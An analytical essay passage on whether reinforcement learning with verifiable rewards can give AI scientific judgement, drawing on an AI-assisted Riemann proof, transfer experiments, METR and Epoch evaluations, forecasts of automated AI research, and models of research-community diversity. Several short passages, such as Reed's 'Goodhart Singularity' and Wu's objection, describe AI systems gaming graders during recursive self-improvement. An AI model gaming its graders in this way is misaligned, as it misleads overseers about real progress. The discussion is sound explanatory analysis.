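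A related result by Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who also used AI heavily, shows that one of the important ideas came from human mathematicians. Tao (2026) explains that they extended a strategy by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. You start with a flow and add a small, rapidly varying ripple in one place. The slower parts of the flow amplify the ripple exponentially, until it dominates the motion shortly before the blowup. Then you add a still finer ripple and repeat the process. The earlier work needed a somewhat rough outside force, whereas Alpöge and Buckmaster made the method work with a perfectly smooth one, which Tao considers a remarkable advance.

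By late November Tao was ranking new results by how well people understood them. His top result in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* was a readable proof that a frictionless fluid can blow up with no outside force. A readable but incomplete argument for the Navier–Stokes equations came second, and the Riemann hypothesis came last because its proof existed only in Lean.

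Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to reconstruct the ideas in the Riemann proof, but they have already started. Within two days, Rubinstein had used three AI systems to draft a 265-page guide that reduced the hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims, which it did not yet prove. By 25 November he was also checking a shortened version of the Lean proof. Alpöge said that most of the original length was probably unnecessary (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The written version ran to about 60,000 pages, and he admitted that an earlier figure of 250,000 had been a joke.

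Cutts (2026) suggests in *AI is turning math into a science* that mathematicians used to be both telescope and astronomer, and that AI is separating the two roles. The comparison fits here because a mathematician with 17 million correct lines is in much the same position as a biologist with AlphaFold. Each has a reliable result but no short explanation of why it holds, and Nielsen's three answers apply to both.

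### Galois and the worth of a concept

In June, five months before the Riemann proof, Patel and Grant Sanderson discussed on the Dwarkesh Podcast what such a proof might look like. Sanderson saw three possibilities. The AI might find a connection between two existing fields. It might build a "new mountain", a body of theory that nobody had before. Or it might simply work harder and produce a thousand pages that taught people very little.

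The actual proof seems to combine the first and the third. It draws on much of the Langlands programme, a vast set of proposed links between number theory and other branches of mathematics. One number theorist said it uses most of his field's work from the last 50 years. It is also extremely long. It is harder to say whether it contains a new mountain, because the people who could recognise one are still reading the proof.

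Sanderson had spent a year studying Galois, and he traced the idea behind group theory back to the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange, around 1770. Lagrange wanted to know why equations of the third and fourth degree have general formulas. Take the expression ab + cd, in which the letters stand for the four solutions of a fourth-degree equation. There are 24 ways to rearrange four letters, but the expression takes only three different values:

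ab + cd, ac + bd, ad + bc

Three values can be the solutions of a third-degree equation, so the fourth-degree problem reduces to one that mathematicians could already solve. To do the same for the fifth degree, Lagrange needed an expression in the five solutions that takes only three or four values over all 120 rearrangements, but no such expression exists. He did not solve the problem, but he had found the right thing to study, which was how rearranging the solutions changes an expression.

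Abel and Galois had both read Lagrange. Abel published his proof in 1824, but the French Academy rejected Galois's work, with some reason, because it was unclear and its proofs were incomplete. Galois died in 1832. Joseph Liouville published Galois's papers in 1846, and Camille Jordan turned the ideas into something like modern group theory in 1870. In the twentieth century, the physicist Murray Gell-Mann used group theory to predict quarks.

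Suppose a developer had scored these three mathematicians' work with a proof checker. Abel would have received a reward of 1, and Lagrange and Galois 0. If GRPO treated them as three rollouts on the same problem, Abel's advantage would be +1.41 and the other two would get −0.71 each. Training would then make the model less likely to produce the two pieces of work that contributed most to group theory. Human judges at the time did not do much better, as Sanderson pointed out. A panel of leading mathematicians in 1831 would also have given Galois a 0.

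The example is a little unfair to RLVR. Lagrange and Abel worked about fifty years apart, but a model could have Lagrange's insight and finish Abel's proof in a single rollout, and the reward would strengthen both. Patel raised a version of this point, asking whether people invent general concepts because they make hard problems easier, in which case an AI working on hard problems should invent them too. He mentioned an AI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians could follow the disproof and learned something from it, though it used concepts they already had.

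RLVR can reward a new concept if it helps with a problem that somebody has posed and does so within the same attempt. Group theory would have met the first condition but probably not the second. Its main value came later, in subjects that Galois had never heard of. Sanderson thought that rewarding an instinct like Galois's would require scoring how small and simple the concepts in a proof are, which is difficult.

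The philosopher Toby Ord made a broader case in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, published in August, shortly before the autumn results. He writes that machines have been taking over parts of mathematics for more than a century. Calculators took over arithmetic, and programs such as Mathematica took over much of algebra. He says proof is next, but he ranks asking the right questions and opening new fields above it.

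Ord's argument about questions rests on how many there are. If a line of a journal holds 80 characters and each can be one of 50 symbols, there are about 10¹³⁶ possible lines. Most are nonsense, but there are still far more meaningful ones than a machine could go through. Even a machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond would never reach the unit distance problem by working through them all. Mathematicians find good questions while looking at only a tiny fraction of the bad ones. Ord saw very little evidence either way on whether AI can do this. There is no good benchmark for it, and therefore no verifiable reward, so he thought a model would have the skill only as a by-product of other training.

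The Riemann proof is some evidence that part of it does. A long proof is made of smaller statements, and the prover has to choose each one worth proving from the same enormous space. Claude and Alpöge could not have got through more than a million declarations by trying possibilities at random, so Claude must be fairly good at asking which lemma would help, at least with an expert guiding it over several months. But the goal was fixed from the start, so a lemma could be judged by whether it brought the proof closer, whereas Riemann had no such goal by which to judge his own question.

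The creation of a new field is even harder for a checker to score. Ord's best examples are the geometries of curved and higher-dimensional spaces, which mathematicians developed in the nineteenth century. He thinks somebody could have explained the main ideas to Euclid in an afternoon with figures drawn in the sand, yet they took another two thousand years to appear. They needed no new evidence or instruments, and a proof checker would have accepted their first theorems at once. They took so long because nobody had thought that such spaces were worth defining.

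Ord says AI may gain this ability very quickly. Patel and Sanderson agreed that it would be hard to benchmark. A company can announce that its model disproved a famous conjecture, but it would convince nobody by announcing that the model had come up with a really good one. Sanderson expected the evidence to come from mathematicians talking differently about these systems, once conversations with a model help them decide what to work on. Tao has begun to encourage such uses. In *An experimental AI-math challenge* (October 2026), he invited people to use AI to explore arguments about a long-standing problem in number theory, to improve human understanding rather than replace it.

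Number theorists have also begun to discuss what the new ideas in the Riemann proof could make possible. The Lean checks of 21 November did not show whether any of these ideas is a concept like Galois's. A sign of that would be mathematicians starting to use the idea on their own problems.

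## Whether skill gained on quick tests carries over to slow ones

Ord expected a model to learn to ask good questions only as a by-product of training on something else. Patel's argument depends on such by-products being small, at least for the skill of choosing between theories. The obvious reason to doubt this is that human scientists such as Einstein had no direct practice at scientific revolutions either.

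Scientists get a lot of quick feedback on small questions. A physicist solves textbook problems and spends years seeing her minor ideas succeed or fail within weeks. She also reads about earlier revolutions and works with people who have good judgement. If this training occasionally produces an Einstein, a model that gets quick feedback on mathematics and code, and reads far more, might develop the same judgement.

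Training on quick tests could improve AI's performance on slow ones directly, if skill at the tasks RLVR can score carries over to judging theories. It could also do so indirectly, if models become good enough at AI research to invent a system that learns as people do. Patel once doubted both routes, but by November 2026 he expected the indirect one to work within a few years.

### Toner's two questions

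In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, published in 2025, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner asked where computers can grade answers to hard problems besides mathematics and coding, and how much improvement in areas where they can will carry over to other tasks. She thought rapid progress required a good answer to at least one of these questions. Skill would not need to carry over if computers could grade every task, and developers could stop at mathematics and code if it carried over fully.

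Toner already saw some skills carrying over from one kind of task to another. Models trained on more code early on got better at logical problems unrelated to code. Reasoning models had learned to break problems into parts and to backtrack and try again when they detected a mistake, which should help almost anywhere. But she said researchers had no principled way to predict how far a skill would carry over.

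GRPO may spread some habits from one subject to another. Suppose four of eight attempts at a programming task pass, so each pass has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. If the model rereads its work in three of the passing attempts and one of the failing ones, the net push towards rereading is 3 − 1 = +2. Because the model uses the same parameters for chemistry or history, it may start rereading its work there too.

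Habits that help in programming can also carry over to science and do harm there. A good programmer drops an idea that keeps failing reliable tests, and RLVR on code will strongly reinforce this habit. An astronomer with the same habit would have given up on a moving Earth because of the apparent sizes of the stars, and a chemist would have given up on Prout's hypothesis because of chlorine's atomic weight. Even if skills transfer well from code, a model might therefore lack the judgement Patel has in mind, which includes knowing when to distrust a test.

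Toner guessed that developers would find automatic checks for a small proportion of what people want from AI, and that a few hundred or thousand hand-made examples per field might then be enough for excellent performance across a much wider range of tasks. The history of science might supply a few hundred conceptual breakthroughs, if we count generously, but models have already read about most of them.

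Models have mostly been trained on descriptions of scientific work, though, which may teach less than practice. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that training data contains the work itself for code, but only descriptions of the work for most other tasks. He compares learning from descriptions to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games, and notes that Claude writes persuasively about the board game Dominion without being very good at it. Much of the history of science is also commentary, because scientists publish the theory that worked and a cleaned-up argument for it, but seldom the years of bad guesses.

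Patel gave a more everyday example in December 2025. A biologist told an AI researcher that part of her job was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looked like one. The researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that it would be easy to train a model for it. But every laboratory prepares its slides a little differently, and Patel thought a separate training pipeline for each would never be worth building. People, by contrast, pick up such skills on the job. In June 2026 he still doubted that practice on tasks developers can simulate would carry over to tasks they can't.

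Patel took the trade in separate training environments as a sign that skills don't carry over well, and that trade has kept growing. In *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, invertedpassion (2026) puts the industry that supplies training data and environments at $10 billion, and describes experts who build a simulated workplace for a single kind of job, such as a cross-border leveraged buyout. The leading laboratories buy thousands of these environments.

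A company's choice to train a valuable skill directly is weaker evidence against carryover than it seems. Direct training may be cheaper or more reliable, even if the model would have learned much of the skill anyway. Patel accepts this for common tools such as web browsers.

### Experiments on transfer

In 2025 Maggie Huan and colleagues compared more than 20 open reasoning models and found that most of those strong in mathematics had not made similar gains elsewhere. To separate transfer from direct training, they then trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone. The copies trained by reinforcement learning also did well in other fields, while copies trained to imitate worked solutions often lost general abilities.

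Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues, also in 2025, trained models with RLVR in six areas. The models improved easily at mathematics, code and science when trained in other areas, but they needed direct training to improve much at logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables. The researchers linked the difference to early training, in which models see a lot of the first three areas and little of the others. On this account, RLVR helps a model use what it has already read. That reading can't include a concept nobody has thought of, though the model may have learned from it the skills needed to find one.

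Another 2025 experiment, by Yang Yue and colleagues, raises a related worry. They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. Models trained with RLVR did better when they had one attempt, but with many attempts the original models solved more problems. An invented example shows how this can happen:

| Chance of solving | Original model | After RLVR |
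|---|---|---|
| Problem A, one attempt | 30% | 90% |
| Problem B, one attempt | 1% | 0% |
| Average, one attempt | 15.5% | 45% |
| Average, 256 attempts | 96% | 50% |

With 256 attempts, the original model's chance of solving problem B is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%. Training has made the common solution reliable and removed the rare one. For science, that loss would outweigh the gain if breakthroughs begin as ideas that a model produces only once in a hundred tries.

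The result doesn't seem to hold generally. Researchers at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer on more varied tasks, and the trained model solved some problems that the original model never solved in any number of attempts. All of these experiments used models much weaker than those of late 2026 and measured performance on problems with known answers. They are good evidence that RLVR can improve performance on tasks outside its training, but they don't show whether a model gets better at choosing between theories.

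Comparisons between the newest models are less controlled. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* uses an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Astra's lead in mathematics, a checkable field, thus did not extend to the neighbouring field of software engineering. But OpenAI and Anthropic presumably train on different mixtures of tasks, so we can't tell how much of Astra's software skill came from training on mathematics.

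### Epoch's test on its own work

Epoch also tested models on work that nobody can grade automatically. Its researcher Anson Ho had earlier given AI his own tasks, and it failed all of them. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger collection of the organisation's regular tasks, including graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch judged them by the standard it applies to people. In October the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

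Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports the November round. None of the six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two were roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmarks. If skill on quick tests carried over to real work in a simple way, this 17-point gap should have been much smaller.

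On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. The reliance on first attempts is the most surprising, because going back to correct a mistake is one of the habits Toner expected to be useful everywhere, and RLVR visibly teaches it in mathematics. But a model gets a signal to go back when a proof or program fails, and it gets no such signal when a research plan is dull.

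The models also rated their own output above better work by people. This matters for developers who want to use a model as the judge where no other check exists. If the judge gives higher scores to plans like those it would write, GRPO will reinforce such plans.

The test covered one organisation's work, and its employees know better than any outsider what their colleagues want. None of the tasks required a model to choose between rival theories or to stay with an unpopular idea for years. Picking out the key findings is an ordinary part of scientific judgement, which a competent analyst uses every week. A model that lacks this skill seems unlikely to have the rarer judgement needed to choose between theories or persist with an unpopular idea, and it might still lack that judgement after acquiring the skill.

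The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan reports that his group found similar limits in creativity and judgement in agents doing open-ended research, but he thinks developers might overcome them soon. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. The gap could grow even while AI improves at both, if it improves faster at the checkable tasks.

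METR, which evaluates AI models, reported on 20 November that the length of the mostly software-related tasks models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. It also found improvement on tasks that are hard to score. The evidence suggests that some skill transfers directly, but not enough to assume that models that improve at mathematics and code will also gain scientific judgement.

### Patel's November essay

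The indirect route needs much less transfer. A model would only have to become very good at AI research, and the systems it built could learn everything else. In December 2025, Patel called this "super implausible". He could not see how an AI without a child's basic ability to learn would solve a problem that people had been working on for most of a century.

In his essay of 13 November 2026, Patel wrote that earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expected AIs to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. He thought the progress that followed would make AIs at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027.

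He had watched AI go from struggling with school competitions to solving famous open problems, and he expects similar progress in AI research. He agrees that AI has been better at finding counterexamples than at building theories. This is a serious limitation in mathematics, where most conjectures matter mainly for the concepts that working on them might produce. He says an AI company, by contrast, wants a training recipe that produces a better model and doesn't much mind if nobody can explain it. Working through thousands of small ideas would therefore be worth far more in machine learning than in mathematics.

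His example is the transformer, which researchers introduced in 2017. Many of them had already seen that attention, which lets a network draw on any part of a long text, could carry information over long distances and make training easier to run in parallel. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If so, the missing step was to combine known parts and test the result, a task that suits a persistent model with wide knowledge of neighbouring fields.

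AI experiments also meet most of the conditions that make a task grindable. A developer can start a thousand small training runs from identical code and data, and each will return a number without the delay of waiting for cells to divide, as in some biology experiments.

Patel adds that the last decade and a half of deep learning has not needed much new theory. The choice of period matters, because it begins at about the time neural networks won wide acceptance. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet had an error rate of 15.3% in an image recognition contest, against 26.2% for the runner-up. In the two decades before that, other methods had often matched or beaten neural networks on the data and computers available, and the few researchers who stayed with networks looked stubborn. Training a model with a verifier built from 2005 benchmarks could easily have taught it to avoid neural networks.

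AI research has therefore had at least one slow and misleading verification loop of its own. The November argument is most convincing if the field can reach human-like learning without another change of direction on that scale. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert doubts that faster engineering will be enough. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), he expects models to become superhuman engineers within a few years, which will make experiments far easier. But he doesn't think this will make the models dramatically different in nature, and he expects good ideas to matter more as execution gets easier.

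### Wu's objection

Cindy Wu objected on X that "climbing a metric involves defining it". She argued that most of the work of building general AI is turning a vague aim into something a model can pursue without gaming it, and that this takes carefully made data and environments. She thought Patel had skipped the hard part by assuming that AI would automate the data too.

Patel replied on 24 November that AI research already has good measures. During early training, a language model learns to predict text, and researchers test it on text they have held back:

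loss = average of log₂(1/p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so the loss is measured in bits, in the same way as minimum description length. If a better training method typically raises p from 1/8 to 1/4, the loss falls from three bits to two. A computer can calculate the loss quickly, and a model can't lower it on new text by writing persuasively.

His measures of progress, which include the test on text up to 1700, differ a good deal in speed and in what they can miss (the times are rough):

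| Measure | Time for a result | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of a small model on held-out text | Minutes to hours | Methods that help only large models |
| Loss of a full-sized model on held-out text | Weeks to months | Whether the model is useful |
| Open mathematical problems solved | Hours to weeks | Skill at work without a proof checker |
| Speed at learning an unfamiliar video game | Hours to days | Skill at work that can't restart |
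| General relativity from text up to 1700 | Months, including training | Whether a failure comes from poor judgement or missing knowledge |

Patel's better reply is that learning algorithms are general even when researchers test them on something narrow. Researchers invented the transformer to improve translation, but it also worked for predicting text and generating images. Developers first built reasoning models using school mathematics and simple programs, then found them useful in many other fields. A method can carry over even if a skill does not, just as someone who finds a better way to learn will learn chemistry faster, even though they don't know any yet.

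He also answered the point about data. In a study that Patel supported, the Princeton student Jerry Han compared public training datasets and network designs from 2019 to 2026. Han found that better data explained more of the progress in early training than better designs did. The data had improved mainly because researchers learned to filter it and generate synthetic text. People who knew only machine learning could do both, so an AI that knew only machine learning might too.

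That answers Wu for early training, but much of her objection concerns later training, when companies pay experts in finance or medicine to build environments and define success. Someone who knows only machine learning can't easily replace these experts. AI agents could speed up the work, for instance by interviewing the experts, but the knowledge still has to come from somebody who does the job.

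Reed's essay, published six months before Patel's, contains a stronger version of the same worry. He thinks a sealed-off AI laboratory would probably produce a "Goodhart Singularity", named after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. According to Reed, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a programming benchmark. An AI that improved its successor on such scores could seem to be approaching superintelligence while mostly learning to satisfy graders. He doesn't think a better learning algorithm would solve this, because a laboratory would need a varied set of real problems to tell which algorithm was better.

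Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's view that even a system trained entirely inside a sealed data centre could have abilities that left humans with very little chance of competing with it. Reed and Christiano may be thinking of different abilities, since a system could be far better than humans at software and strategy but not yet have shown that it can judge theories in physics.

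### When a small experiment misleads

Quick tests can also mislead within AI research, because some training methods help little or even do harm in small models but help a great deal in large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented figures in which a design called mixture of experts makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run and four times as efficient in a run that uses 100,000 times more computation.

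Suppose eight rollouts each propose a change to a training method, and a developer scores them with small runs. Six propose a minor adjustment that raises efficiency to 1.05 times its old value. Two propose a method that lowers it to 0.95 times in a small model but would quadruple it in a large one. GRPO would give each minor adjustment an advantage of +0.58 and each proposal of the better method −1.73, penalising the better method just as it penalised the better theory that fitted the data of its day less well.

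The developer can repair this with a few large runs, since their results arrive in months instead of centuries. Davidson thinks the problem probably won't slow overall progress much, because AI companies likely measure their gains every few months. But his estimate is only about overall progress, and it doesn't show that a model trained mostly on small experiments would learn to propose the methods that look bad in them.

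### What METR found

Patel's forecast also rests on signs that AI is already speeding up AI research. METR spent three months inside Anthropic and reported on 5 November that the company's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier. METR estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI assistance accounted for 80% of the acceleration (Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*).

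If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase. Without it the pace would have been 1.2, so AI multiplied the speed of progress by 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7. Patel expects automated researchers to make as much progress in one year as was made between GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-6 in 2026, which is about six times the average pace of those years. The measured speed-up is therefore real progress in the direction he predicts, but still far smaller than he expects.

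The report has some obvious weaknesses. Anthropic commissioned it shortly before selling shares to the public, and withheld the evidence that METR had found most useful. The report's central figure also covers well-scoped tasks, where everyone expects AI to be strongest.

The other figures Patel cites measure how much researchers use AI. Among OpenAI's researchers, the heaviest tenth of users went from using about $1,000 of AI coding agents a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Narayanan argues that delegating tasks is not the same as automating them, and that automating tasks does not necessarily speed up research. Software companies where AI writes nearly all the code release products moderately faster, he says, but he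 thinks the benefit to users is still unclear.

In a second report, on 24 November, METR rearranged figures that OpenAI had published on perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the loss, and the resulting plot showed progress speeding up around March 2026. The measurement is precise, but it leaves the cause open. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) suggested a more mundane cause than automated research, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up its early training for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, with plenty of computing power in reserve. gw doesn't insist that this is true, but calls it the explanation to beat.

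Researchers can measure the loss to several decimal places, but they can't determine from that whether AI caused the improvement, which is Duhem's problem again. This uncertainty matters less for training than for forecasting. A developer can reward a better recipe without knowing why it works, but someone forecasting 2030 needs to know whether the acceleration will continue.

### Are the May and November positions compatible?

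Patel's May essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast is consistent with his November forecast. In the essay, he claimed that developers can't easily train a model directly on big conceptual breakthroughs. In the forecast, they would instead train models on AI research, where he thinks quick scores are good enough, and the resulting AIs would invent better ways to learn. He also makes a point there much like the May one, that inventing topology or group theory matters far more than settling a question about distances between dots.

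The real change is from Patel's view in December that an AI that learns poorly was very unlikely to discover how to build one that learns well. By November he saw that discovery as closer to the work AI already does well, and he writes that he hadn't believed his own forecast a couple of months earlier. This change makes the May claim less important for predicting what AI will do, but it doesn't make the claim false.

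The two are still in some tension. "Every field" includes theoretical physics, so by 2030 AIs would have to judge new theories as well as the best physicists do. Patel reconciles them by arguing that an AI that learned as efficiently as people could acquire judgement as people do. That is plausible, since people show that such judgement can be learned. But it is the least tested step in the forecast, because none of the quick tests that would guide the work measures improvement in this kind of judgement. Narayanan makes a similar point about research in general, that true progress "only becomes clear in retrospect", so people end up optimising for something else.

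Forecasters disagree about how quickly that step would follow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, distinguishes an AI that can take over AI research from one that outperforms top experts at all white-collar work, and expects the first to lead quickly to the second. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance of AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029 above 50%, while Ege Erdil puts it at around 20%. Erdil expects that by 2027 AIs will be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online games store, but his median date for full automation is 2040. He seems to think a model can pass tests similar to Patel's long before it can do everything people do.

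Even if Patel is right about 2030, better learning would not bring the evidence any sooner. An AI with the judgement of a great physicist could not have seen the stars shift any better than Brahe could, and it would still have had to decide which theory to work on in the meantime.

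## Keeping rival research programmes alive

A physicist working alone has to pick a theory, but a community can pursue several at once. Patel's second conclusion was that communities of AI scientists will need members who stubbornly hold to different programmes. In his Dwarkesh Podcast essay, he adds that some of them should keep dormant programmes alive in case they prove useful.

Patel makes two claims here, one about variety and one about stubbornness. A community has variety if its members work on different theories, and a member is stubborn if she keeps to her theory when there is evidence against it. Stubborn people are one source of variety, and in human science they may have been the main one. But philosophers have studied the problem with simple mathematical models since 1990, and in several of these models the variety comes from people who aren't stubborn.

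### Believing a theory and working on it

In 1774 nearly every chemist in Europe believed that burning objects release a substance called phlogiston. By 1804 Antoine Lavoisier's chemistry had replaced that theory. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Kitcher (1990) imagines that at noon on 23 April 1787 an experiment lowered the probability of the phlogiston theory from 0.51 to 0.49. If every chemist had followed the evidence, they would all have switched theories as soon as they heard the result. Each would have acted reasonably, but nobody would have been left working on a theory with a 49% chance of being true.

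Kitcher separates believing a theory from pursuing it. A chemist can think Lavoisier is probably right and still work on phlogiston because too few others are doing so. This choice makes sense for a member of a community that wants to find the truth eventually, though it would be odd for someone who only wanted true beliefs for herself.

Kitcher is also grateful to scientists who persist with a theory most of their colleagues reject. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that moving the continents would take impossibly large forces. Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept developing the theory of continental drift anyway, and Kitcher thinks geology was better off for it. Geology needed someone to do du Toit's work, but that person didn't have to share his confidence in the theory.

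Kitcher's main model concerns a molecule whose structure everyone wants to know. Chemists can use X-rays (method I) or build models by guesswork (method II). In one version, the chance that a method succeeds with n people on it is:

chance of success = p × (1 − e^(−kn))

Here p is the chance of success with unlimited people, and k sets how quickly extra people help. Suppose there are 20 chemists, k is 0.5, and p is 0.5 for X-rays and 0.3 for guesswork. Kitcher assumes that the two methods can't both succeed, so their chances add up:

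| | On method I | On method II | Chance of finding the structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses the better method | 20 | 0 | 50.0% |
| Best possible split | 11 | 9 | 79.5% |
| Each chemist wants a prize | 13 | 7 | 79.0% |

The split works because the first few people on a method contribute most of the benefit. If guesswork had only a 1% chance, the best split would still give it six of the 20 chemists, since the last six people on X-rays add almost nothing. This is encouraging for a developer who can run many copies of an AI, because the more workers there are, the less is lost by assigning some of them to a method that is unlikely to succeed.

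### What prizes do

Chemists can reach the split in the last row of the table without being stubborn or public-spirited. Suppose whoever finds the structure wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to be that person. If all 20 chemists use X-rays, each has a 2.5% chance of winning. The first to switch to guesswork has almost a 12% chance, so people will switch until no one can improve their chance by switching. If k is large, the number on method I settles near p₁N / (p₁ + p₂), where N is the number of chemists. Here that gives 12.5, and the stable split in whole people is 13 on method I and 7 on the other.

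Self-interest can also keep everyone on the same method. In another version of the model, a method needs a critical mass of workers. If guesswork needs seven people to reach its full potential, someone who switches to it alone may have a chance below 2%, worse than the 2.5% she already has. So nobody switches, even though seven people who switched together would each have a chance of about 4.3%. Kitcher concludes that some "local autocracy" can help, because a laboratory director can move a whole team at once, as a developer can move a thousand copies of an AI.

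Scientific credit mostly goes to whoever makes a discovery first. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Michael Strevens argues that this rule allocates effort well when a second success adds little to the first. Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, explains how it compares with a scheme that rewards programmes for their expected contribution. Scientists spread out under both, but more of them join the most promising programmes when only the winner gets credit. In *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), Strevens examines how the rule can fail.

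Neither Kitcher's prize nor the priority rule gives scientists much reason to work on the dormant programmes that Patel worries about. If a programme may take a century to produce results, almost no credit for it will go to anyone now alive, so the people who work on it need some other motive, most obviously conviction. This is probably the best argument for stubbornness in human science.

Romero also points out that credit for being first doesn't depend on being right. A large project that retested published psychology findings reproduced only about 39% of them. The biotechnology company Amgen tried to repeat 53 landmark cancer studies and succeeded with 11%. Other researchers had cited the studies Amgen couldn't repeat about as often as the ones it could. A community of AI scientists that rewarded only new results would presumably have the same weakness.

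Nielsen told Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast that scientists set these rules by agreement. He used to ask biologists why they didn't post early drafts of their papers online, and they said biology was so competitive that they had to protect their claim to be first. Physicists told him they posted drafts quickly because physics was so competitive. If the rules are this flexible, a developer can choose different ones for AI.

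RLVR could use a version of Kitcher's prize. Suppose eight rollouts all solve a problem, six by a common method and two by a rare one. GRPO gives all eight an advantage of zero. If each method instead earned a total reward of 1, divided equally among the rollouts that used it, the six would get 1/6 each and the two would get 1/2 each. Their advantages would be −0.58 and +1.73, so training would favour the rare method. A program would have to recognise which rollouts used the same method, which is easier for proofs than for theories. The rare method would also have to pass the verifier, so this wouldn't have helped a theory when the evidence available at the time was against it.

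### How a community can drop the better method

Kitcher's chemists know how promising each method is. The philosopher Kevin Zollman dropped this assumption in his 2007 and 2010 models, in which scientists have to find out by trying the methods.

1. There are two methods, with success rates of 0.5 and 0.499. The scientists don't know these rates.
2. Each scientist starts with a random opinion of each method, which consists of two numbers, α and β, between 0 and 4. She behaves as if she had already seen α successes and β failures, so she expects a success rate of α / (α + β).
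3. In each round, she picks the method she expects to do better and tries it 1,000 times.
4. She adds the new successes to α and the new failures to β, using her own results and those of the colleagues she is in contact with.
5. The simulation repeats this for 10,000 rounds and then checks whether everyone has settled on the better method.

If a scientist starts with α = 1 and β = 3, she expects a success rate of 0.25. After 490 successes in 1,000 tries, she expects 491 / 1,004, or about 0.489.

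In 1,000 tries, the better method averages only one more success than the worse one, while luck typically moves the count by about 16. A bad early run can therefore make the better method look clearly worse. Scientists then stop using it, so they get no new results that could correct the mistake. A lucky run with the worse method does less harm, because scientists keep using it and new results gradually bring its average down.

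If everyone sees every result, one unlucky batch of results can lead the whole community to drop the better method at the same time. If the scientists form a ring and each hears only from two neighbours, most of them never see that batch. Some keep using the better method, and their results eventually spread round the ring. In Zollman's simulations, rings took longer to agree than fully connected communities but were wrong less often.

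Zollman's real-world example is research on stomach ulcers. Some researchers suggested in the nineteenth century that bacteria cause ulcers. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria living in the stomach in biopsies from more than 1,000 patients. On the usual account, nearly everyone then turned to treatments that reduce stomach acid. Palmer had used a stain that doesn't show these bacteria well, so an unexamined assumption about his method had misled the field. John Lykoudis, a doctor in Greece, treated ulcers with antibiotics from 1958, apparently with success, but couldn't publish his results and was eventually fined. Robin Warren saw the bacteria in 1979, and he and Barry Marshall won a Nobel Prize in 2005 for showing that they cause most ulcers.

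Strong initial beliefs can also keep scientists from abandoning the better method. A scientist who starts with α and β both at 2 and then sees 450 successes in 1,000 tries lowers her estimate from 0.5 to 0.450. With both at 3,000, she would lower it only to 0.493. When Zollman allowed starting values in the thousands, the ranking eventually reversed. Fully connected communities became the most reliable because their members no longer gave up too soon, and rings became the least reliable because many had still not agreed after 10,000 rounds.

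In this model, either stubbornness or limited communication can keep disagreement alive, but a community with too much of both stays divided. Zollman concluded that science needs transient diversity, which is disagreement that lasts long enough for scientists to test the options and then ends. Patel is right that some disagreement has to survive bad evidence, but his account of biases pursued "unrelentingly" doesn't explain how that disagreement should end.

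### When sparse communication helps

Later work shows that sparse communication helps in fewer cases than Zollman thought. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeats his 2007 simulations with a wider range of settings. In these simulations, the simulated scientists all know that one method works half the time, and they have to learn whether a new one is slightly better or slightly worse.

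When the new method's true success rate was 0.51, a ring of ten scientists was right more often than a fully connected community, but by less than 2%. At 0.525 and above, there was no difference, because misleading results are then too rare for protection against them to matter. If ten scientists each try the new method 1,000 times, luck typically moves their total by about 50 successes. The method's real advantage adds only 10 successes at a rate of 0.501, but 250 at 0.525.

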